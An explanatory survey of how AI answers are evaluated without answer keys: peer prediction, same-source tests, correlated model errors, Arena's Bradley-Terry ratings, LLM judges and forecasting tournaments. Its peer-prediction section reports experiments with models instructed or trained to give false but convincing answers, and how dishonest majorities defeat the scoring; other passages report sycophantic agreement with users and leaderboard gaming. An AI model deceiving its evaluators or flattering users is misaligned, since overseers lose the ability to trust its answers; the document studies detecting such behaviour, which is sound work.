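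Ai and colleagues found that the surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote when applied to language models' answers. They estimated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how often their answers coincided on other questions, rather than asking for predictions directly. In a simulation with four raters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the majority was right 85% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 80%. Reversing the rule's correction, to favour answers the original rule would have marked down, gave 90%. But the simulated raters made unrelated mistakes, so they had no common misconception for the surprisingly popular rule to correct.

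### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps predict other people's answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described an early version in 2005. A related method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. Qiu, Carroll and Allen adapted peer prediction to language models in a 2026 paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

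Each round involves three models. One is the source, whose answer is being scored. Another is the target, which has answered the same question. A third, the predictor, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. Qiu and colleagues call this third model the expert, but it may be far weaker than the other two. The source's score for the round is:

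log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores -0.69. Every participant acts as both source and target, and the scores are added across rounds. In practice, the answers include reasoning and are several hundred words long. The predictor first sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, as examples of how they tend to respond, and is never asked which answer is better.

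Someone who correctly answers 4 to the rolling-circle puzzle can usually guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. A well-informed answer should therefore be more useful for predicting a poorly informed one than the other way around.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium when all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. Distorting an answer can destroy information about the other answers but cannot create any. They also prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when beliefs vary within limits, provided the participants and predictors are numerous and drawn from the same population.

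Neither theorem covers collusion, and honesty need not be the only best equilibrium. If every participant swapped yes and no, their answers would be just as informative to a predictor that accounted for the swap, and the scores would not change. "Honest" means only that models report what they believe, so models that share a false belief can score well by reporting it.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, using the correct answers only to check the results. When they scored three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), the larger versions tended to score higher. Across domains, the average score had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The humanities result is discouraging for the use of peer prediction on moral or philosophical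 questions.

The researchers also instructed some copies of a model to give false but convincing answers and others to be honest, then checked whether the scores could separate them. Models that graded each answer directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and worked even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the predictor. A predictor with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model a higher score than the deceptive copy on 80% of questions.

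Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on a witness's testimony more than a capable one, who can work out most of the case without it, so a truthful witness helps the weak juror more and a lying one does the weak juror more harm. The same pattern appeared with a model that had learned to mislead during ordinary training on human approval. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters.

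The results were uneven, though. A 3-billion-parameter predictor favoured the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44% of questions. In a separate test of whether scores tracked the correctness of individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge gave a correlation of 0.24. An evaluator would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose a predictor, and that predictor might not be the right choice for questions without known answers. The method is meant for powerful systems, but none of the deception tests used a participant larger than 27 billion parameters, which is much smaller than those systems.

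Dishonest majorities were also a problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest models still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

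Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler question that any chatbot can answer. They show a language model two responses, such as two summaries, and ask whether they describe the same source document. The score is:

share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs rejected − 1

If the model recognises 80% of the matching pairs and rejects 90% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. A summary vague enough to describe any document scores close to zero, because the model cannot tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

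Robertson and Koyejo tested this on ten sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews, written by models following about 30 strategies, some faithful and some manipulative or lazy. On translations and summaries, the score ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair containing a bad one 70–77% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, was right 54–68% of the time when it was shown the source and asked which response was better. Flipping the case of letters or adding padding lowered the score's accuracy on one set of summaries, but never below 70%.

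The figure was only 54% for peer reviews of scientific papers. Robertson and Koyejo suggest that reviews leave out so much of a paper that two honest reviews may have little in common. This is a serious limitation because reviewing is the only one of the three tasks that consists mainly of judgment. But direct grading was no better. GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer the bad reviews when it compared them without seeing the papers.

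### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Raters can share information that has nothing to do with quality. In an example from *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), graders mark essays, half of which are long. Anyone can see an essay's length, so two graders who report it always agree, and their reports share 0.69 units of information. Two graders who honestly report the quality of the writing sometimes disagree, and their reports share only 0.22 units. Graders paid for shared information would therefore earn about three times as much by reporting length instead of quality. Language models might settle on a similar convention without planning to collude, for example by favouring longer answers or a particular format.

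One remedy is to give no credit for information anyone could see at a glance. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* does this for peer reviews by scoring only what a review adds to superficial information, though the evaluator still has to decide what is superficial.

Raters who always give the safe answer can also look accurate. If most plans deserve funding, a method that estimates a single accuracy for each rater would give a high score to a reviewer who approves them all. Dawid and Skene's full model can avoid this because it estimates accuracy separately for good and bad plans, and this reviewer would get 100% on the good plans and 0% on the bad ones. Peer prediction gives little credit for an answer that the predictor had already rated as likely.

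Yet peer prediction also gives no credit for knowledge that only one participant has. If a model notices a flaw in a research plan that no other participant could find, mentioning it will not help predict the others' answers. These scores are therefore most likely to miss the rare insights that a research director would most want to hear. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one to know something, but they describe this as a heuristic, not a robust solution.

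### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are probably related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

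Using one model's answers to grade other models distorts the results. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts the wrong answers it shares with them. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examined models that judged which response was better. Among ten judges built from five small models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, so by the formula for correlated experts the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent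 to 1.4 independent judges.

Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones increased the independent evidence, but not necessarily the accuracy. Six leading models and five small ones provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, but their majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. Ignoring shared errors can also lead researchers to conclude too soon that one system is better. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between systems looked significant only if every vote counted as separate evidence.

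A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often failed to pick it.

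Even a perfect method of choosing among the answers cannot help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems and found that all of them missed the same 5.2%. That was more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models erred together. The rate at which pairs err together does not determine how often the whole group does, as with the three judges whose majority could be right 55% or 85% of the time.

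These studies used questions with answer keys, mostly about facts or mathematics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to testing judgment. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because unexpected events surprise every sensible forecaster, but that applies to people too. With a correlation of 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

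*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Random variation in one model's repeated answers averaged out. But different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 after controlling for extreme values. Averaging across models barely reduced this shared bias on three of the four question sets, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold.

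Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to learn which mistakes judges share, then choosing a voting method to suit. For questions without an answer key, those examples have to come from a different kind of question. Judges that rarely make the same mistakes in mathematics might still often do so when deciding which research is worth doing.

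## Choosing the better of two answers

The judges that Hossain and colleagues studied only had to say which of two responses was better. Chatbot developers rely on the same kind of choice because it is easier than giving a score. Someone who marks essays out of ten has to decide what a seven means and apply that standard consistently. A harsh grader and a lenient one may disagree on every mark but rank the essays in the same order, and pairwise preferences record only the order. Judges who see two answers side by side can also notice what one includes and the other leaves out.

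A choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is good. If two forecasts for 2040 are both worthless, one is still chosen as the better. The choice also doesn't record whether the preferred answer was slightly better or much better.

### From choices to ratings

A model that wins 60% of its comparisons against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones, so a ranking has to take account of who met whom. The usual method is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a single number, its strength, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b:

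chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by about 174, which puts them on the scale of chess ratings. The formula then becomes:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

The gap is A's rating minus B's. With a gap of 100 points, A's predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%. It rises to 76% with a gap of 200 and 91% with a gap of 400. Adding 500 to every rating would not change any prediction, so a rating is meaningful only relative to others on the same leaderboard.

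Suppose voters compare three models, with 100 votes on each pair:

| Comparison | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64 | 36 |
| B against C | 64 | 36 |
| A against C | 76 | 24 |

Ratings of 1,100 for A, 1,000 for B and 900 for C fit these votes almost exactly. A computer finds such ratings by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With those values, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For example, A won 140 of its 200 comparisons, and the formula predicts 64 wins against B and 76 against C. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two rows would still have put them 200 points apart, so a new model can be ranked without being compared with every old one.

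This shortcut assumes that if voters prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Condorcet showed in 1785 that they may not. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, every model wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although one model in each pair actually wins 67% of the time.

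The ranking can mislead when some pairs are compared more often than others. If the organisers show A against B three times as often as the other pairs, A scores about 33 points above C, and C about 33 above B. A is now on top, although two-thirds of voters still prefer C to A. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) tested several rating systems on real votes and found that Bradley-Terry could be accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when they were uneven.

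### The Arena leaderboard

The best-known public ranking of this kind is Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may vote, but only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking.

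The person who asked the question is therefore the judge, whether or not they know the subject. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in November 2025 the company classed only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level. It also records that Arena thins out very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Arena discards conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, and drops voters whose choices look arbitrary. Since July 2025 it has also given less weight to pairs of models that meet often, which counteracts the problem with A, B and C above. LMArena has published the code for the fit as *Arena-Rank*.

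On 22 November 2026, the chat leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9.2 million votes. Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. A seven-point gap predicts that Carbon will beat Argon 51% of the time. A week earlier, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a margin of error of ±10 points for Carbon's rating, based on 4,273 votes. So the votes did not establish which of the two was better. Arena now prints the range of positions that the margins of error allow beside each rank.

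Even the tenth-ranked model, at 1,501 points, should beat Carbon about 46% of the time. The order can also be surprising. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, which is from the same company and had joined the leaderboard in February.

Arena now sells evaluations to companies, including the developers whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that this work was bringing in $100 million a year by June.

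### Correcting for style

In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked higher than many users thought it deserved. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, traced part of its success to the length and layout of its answers. The correction that LMSYS introduced adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference in strength, a − b, becomes:

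a − b + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in lists) + …

The computer estimates the style coefficients, c₁ and so on, from the same votes as the strengths. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, c₁ rises, and models that write long answers no longer get credit for those wins.

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. After rescaling each measure so that a typical difference equals 1, LMSYS got a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. An answer that is longer by the typical amount should therefore win about 56% of the time when the models are equally strong. Formatting seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out, probably because heavily formatted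 answers also tend to be long.

With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena later added emoji and tone, using a language model to label how positive or negative each answer was. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate expected from a 100-point rating advantage. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

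These are correlations, as both LMSYS and Arena acknowledge. An answer that works through a calculation step by step will be longer than one that doesn't, and may also be more likely to be right. The correction cannot separate the two effects, so it may take away credit the model deserves. The coefficients also may not apply to other uses. Arena found in August 2025 that style had different effects in web search than in ordinary chat, and went back to the uncorrected formula for search while it studied those effects.

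In May 2026, after it began turning some ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons, it added two further corrections. One was for voters in those chats favouring the answer on the left. The other was for the advantage held by models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Each of these corrections adjusts for a feature that someone has thought to measure. If a wrong answer and a right one have the same length, layout and tone, the corrections don't change the vote.

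### Submitting many models and publishing one

Developers can also improve their ranking by choosing which models to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models and found that Arena let some companies test unreleased models under codenames and then publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 models this way before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 from January to March that year. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

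This inflates scores even if the models are identical. Suppose a company enters 20 copies of a model, and chance moves each copy's measured rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation). On average, the highest of the 20 ratings will be about 19 points above the true rating. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

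Researchers disagree about how much a company gains in practice from testing several versions. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another it reports about 50 points from testing 20. A rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports that 50 identical entries made a negligible difference in a separate simulation, and argues that the original result depended entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues assumed.

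Much of this disagreement depends on whether the entries are identical. The ratings of identical copies differ only by chance, and the differences shrink as more votes come in. Real candidates for release differ in how much voters like them, so a company that picks the favourite keeps its advantage however many votes are cast. The chosen model is better at winning votes, but its answers may not be better.

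Arena replied that all developers may test several versions, and that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It also defended the practice, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response avoided the main point, which was that companies could hide the scores of the versions they rejected.

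Meta reached second place on Arena with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned to please voters and was quite different from the model people could use. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version also did less well when Arena corrected for tone and emoji. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they release.

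Singh and colleagues also found that companies received very different amounts of data from the site. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. To see whether the data helped, they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, it won 49.9% of comparisons, against 23.5% for a version trained without Arena data. The benefit on other tasks was limited, so the model had apparently learned what does well on Arena more than it had improved in general.

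### Language models as judges

People are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to choose instead. This model, called the judge, receives the question, both answers and instructions on what to look for, then picks the better answer. Some developers have it write its own answer first. Evaluators then present the same pair in the opposite order, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

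Suppose a judge gives answer X a 60% chance of being better when X comes first and a 35% chance when it comes second. Averaging the two cancels the judge's bias toward the first position and gives X a 47.5% chance, slightly below the other answer's. If the evaluator records only the winner each time, the two verdicts contradict each other, and the pair counts as a tie or an error.

In the 2023 work that popularised LLM judges, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 65% of pairs of similar answers. Baig and colleagues found that newer models still changed some verdicts when they swapped the order of proposals in TASTE.

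Length can affect a judge as much as it affects a voter. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues compared a version of GPT-4 with itself, using another language model as the judge. Against its ordinary answers, GPT-4 won 23% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64% when told to be verbose. A correction similar to Arena's narrowed the range to 42–52%. Signs of authority can also influence a judge. In 2024 Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that adding invented references to answers could change the verdicts of both people and models.

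Judges may also favour their own writing, and removing the names would not prevent this if a model prefers the way it writes. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than human voters did, and an early version of Claude gave its own answers one about 25 points higher. These figures are hard to interpret because the voters may have been wrong where they disagreed with the model. Kim and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing judges on questions with answer keys.

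Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, tested whether judges can recognise a correct answer when they cannot rely on style. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times each. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, neither answer had an advantage in style. The judges saw each of the 350 pairs in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

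GPT-4o scored 51% with simple instructions and 57% when told to answer the question first. Tan and colleagues compare these results with the 50% expected from random guessing. That comparison is a little harsh, because a judge that flipped a coin each time would choose correctly in both orders only 25% of the time. A judge with steady preferences unrelated to correctness would score about 50%. The best judge, o3-mini, scored 81% when it reasoned at length and 71% when it reasoned briefly.

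Tan and colleagues also asked some of the models to solve the problems themselves:

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Programming: solving | Programming: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 74% | 60% | 59% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 88% | 64% | 61% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 64% | 26% | 38% | 64% |

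Comparing two answers may be easier than scoring each one, but it is not reliably easier than answering the question, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little chance of recognising it. Judging was easier in mathematics, where an error may be visible in one line, and harder in programming, where a judge that can't run the code has to imagine what it will do.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 64% to 45% when Tan and colleagues built the pairs from its own answers instead of GPT-4o's. Favouritism can't explain the drop, because Claude wrote both answers in each new pair. Claude answered these questions inconsistently and had trouble telling its good attempts from its bad ones. An evaluator who asks a model to choose the best of its own research plans may have the same problem.

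Judges have improved a great deal since these tests, as the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' experiments showed. But those experiments, like JudgeBench, used comparisons where the researchers already knew which response was better.

### When the voter cannot check

One JudgeBench question is about how much information a noisy communication channel can carry. The correct answer is 0.5 bits. The incorrect answer, 0.7925 bits, comes from treating a limit on the channel's total output, noise included, as a limit on the signal alone. Both answers use the standard formula and set out their steps neatly. A voter who has never studied the subject can only compare how well the two explanations read.

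Tan and colleagues argue that correctness should come before style, and that style should decide only between answers that are equally correct. Voters who don't know which answer is correct can't follow that rule, and a judge that learned to imitate them can't either. GPT-4o matched the reference choices about 80% of the time on MT-Bench, an earlier test based on human preferences, but only 57% of the time on JudgeBench, where the labels depended on correctness. JudgeBench is also harder, so the change in labels doesn't explain the whole difference, but a judge can clearly agree with people and still be poor at finding the right answer.

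Confidence makes errors harder to notice. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo told language models to sound more or less assertive and asked people to check the answers. More careful checks showed that people missed more of the factual errors when the answers sounded assertive. This is a particular problem for forecasts and policy advice, where a good answer often has to admit that the evidence is weak. People may prefer an answer that simply declares what will happen to one that gives a 55% probability and explains its doubts.

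Voters also like to be agreed with. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a false belief over one that corrected it. On a disputed moral question, where there is no accepted correction, a model can do well with every voter by agreeing with each of them.

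Votes on Arena may separate models more clearly when voters can check more. On its web-development board, people can open the page that each model built and see whether it works. In IT之家's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on that board, 134 points above the tenth model. That gap predicts a 68% win rate for first place against tenth, compared with 54% in chat. Models may just differ more in programming than in conversation. But Fable 5.2, which came only eighth in chat, also led Arena's agent board, which uses signs of success such as whether people download the files a model has made.

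One remedy is to have experts choose, since they can check more than the public can. On questions without an answer key, this helps only if the experts can tell good answers from bad, and the TASTE researchers at first agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

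## Waiting for the outcome: forecasting tournaments

Once the votes are counted, we can see which of two election forecasts came closer, without asking people to judge which is better. A forecasting tournament makes this comparison on dozens or hundreds of questions and ranks people and AI systems by how well their probabilities matched the outcomes.

### Writing a question and settling it

Organisers need questions whose answers will be beyond dispute once the outcome is known. "Will relations between India and Pakistan get worse?" is too vague, because two fair-minded people could watch the same events and give different answers. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger quote a better question in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which asked whether hostilities between the two countries would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties, including at least one death, between 2 June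 and 30 September 2025. Organisers also state in advance which source will decide the answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, used US government energy statistics to settle a question about the average price of gasoline in April 2026, which was $4.103 a gallon.

Forecasters enter their probabilities before a question closes, and the organisers score those probabilities at resolution, when the outcome becomes known. Some questions never reach resolution. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems.

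### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The most common score is one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²), while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

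Such a score is useful only if forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but reports f. The expected Brier score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p. Any other report makes the expected score worse, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

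Using the plain gap instead of its square would reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70%, but 0.30, the best possible, for saying 100%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the AI benchmark ForecastBench, adopted a "Brier Index" in March 2026 to make scores easier to read. The index equals 100% × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds wrote in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it equals 100% minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is not a strictly proper score, and the institute conceded the error. The benchmark's rankings didn't change, because a lower average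 Brier score always gives a higher index.

The other common proper score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Here a higher score, closer to zero, is better:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

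The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave a disaster a 1% chance from one who gave it 0.1%, though the difference would matter a great deal to an insurer. The logarithmic score does distinguish them, but it has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

Evaluators can also make a proper score misleading by summarising it badly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared 12 models with expert forecasters on Metaculus questions from 2024 and concluded that the experts were far ahead, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3. But the experts' score was a median across questions, while o3's was a mean. The experts' mean was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's. A median ignores how bad the worst misses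 are, so a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is right 51% of the time has a median Brier score of zero. Comparing the two means is not fair either, because the experts answered only 157 of the 334 questions.

### Calibration and telling events apart

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. It is easy to achieve without knowing anything. Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and half of the events happen:

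| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 50% on all 100 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Jon | 80% on 50 questions, 20% on the other 50 | 40 and 10 | 0.16 |
| Lea | 95% on Jon's first 50, 5% on the rest | 40 and 10 | 0.1825 |

Ida is perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone. Jon is equally well calibrated, and he can also tell likely events from unlikely ones. Lea sorts the events exactly as well as Jon but is overconfident. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score separates these abilities:

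Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability occurred. For Lea, it is 0.15², or 0.0225. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency. It is 0.3², or 0.09, for both Jon and Lea, and zero for Ida. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

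Anyone who knew Lea's track record could correct her forecasts by reading every 95% as 80%, but no such correction would improve Ida's. Overconfidence like Lea's was common among the models Lu tested. One model assigned near-certain probabilities to events that happened about half the time.

The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. If only 10% of the events in a set happen, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 and appears to beat Jon. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add that the usual ways of splitting the score were designed for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and don't carry over easily to tournaments that mix topics and time spans.

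### The human record

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, began collecting experts' political and economic forecasts in the 1980s. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on these subjects for a living. A typical question offered three possibilities, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each possibility the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

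In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament in which five research teams competed on about 500 questions. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or together, with or without a short course in probability. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. Each year the project named its top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in separate teams. Most of their advantage persisted in later years, whereas an advantage due to luck would have disappeared. The project did so much better than its rivals that IARPA stopped funding the others after two years.

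Superforecasters don't always beat specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including both groups, about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

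### Professionals against bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters in a series now called FutureEval. The entrants are programs called bots, which typically search for news, prompt one or more language models for a probability, and submit the result.

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Metaculus chose ten professionals for their records and for explaining their reasoning clearly, and they answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions the professionals hadn't answered, so that lucky guesses on the comparison questions couldn't help a bot get picked. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was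 the median of its members' probabilities.

Metaculus then gave the bot team a head-to-head score on each question:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

If the bots give an event a probability of 80% and the professionals give it 70%, the bots score 13 when the event happens and −41 when it doesn't. The score is the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, so it is still proper, and because both teams face the same question, a hard question doesn't count against either team. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

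| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, because the interval implied by the p-value, shown in the last row of the table, is also consistent with either team being several points better.

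The professionals still did well individually. They took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. In the spring they beat the bots on 64% of questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions they won, which brought the averages close together. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on the others, though there were too few questions of each type to be confident about this.

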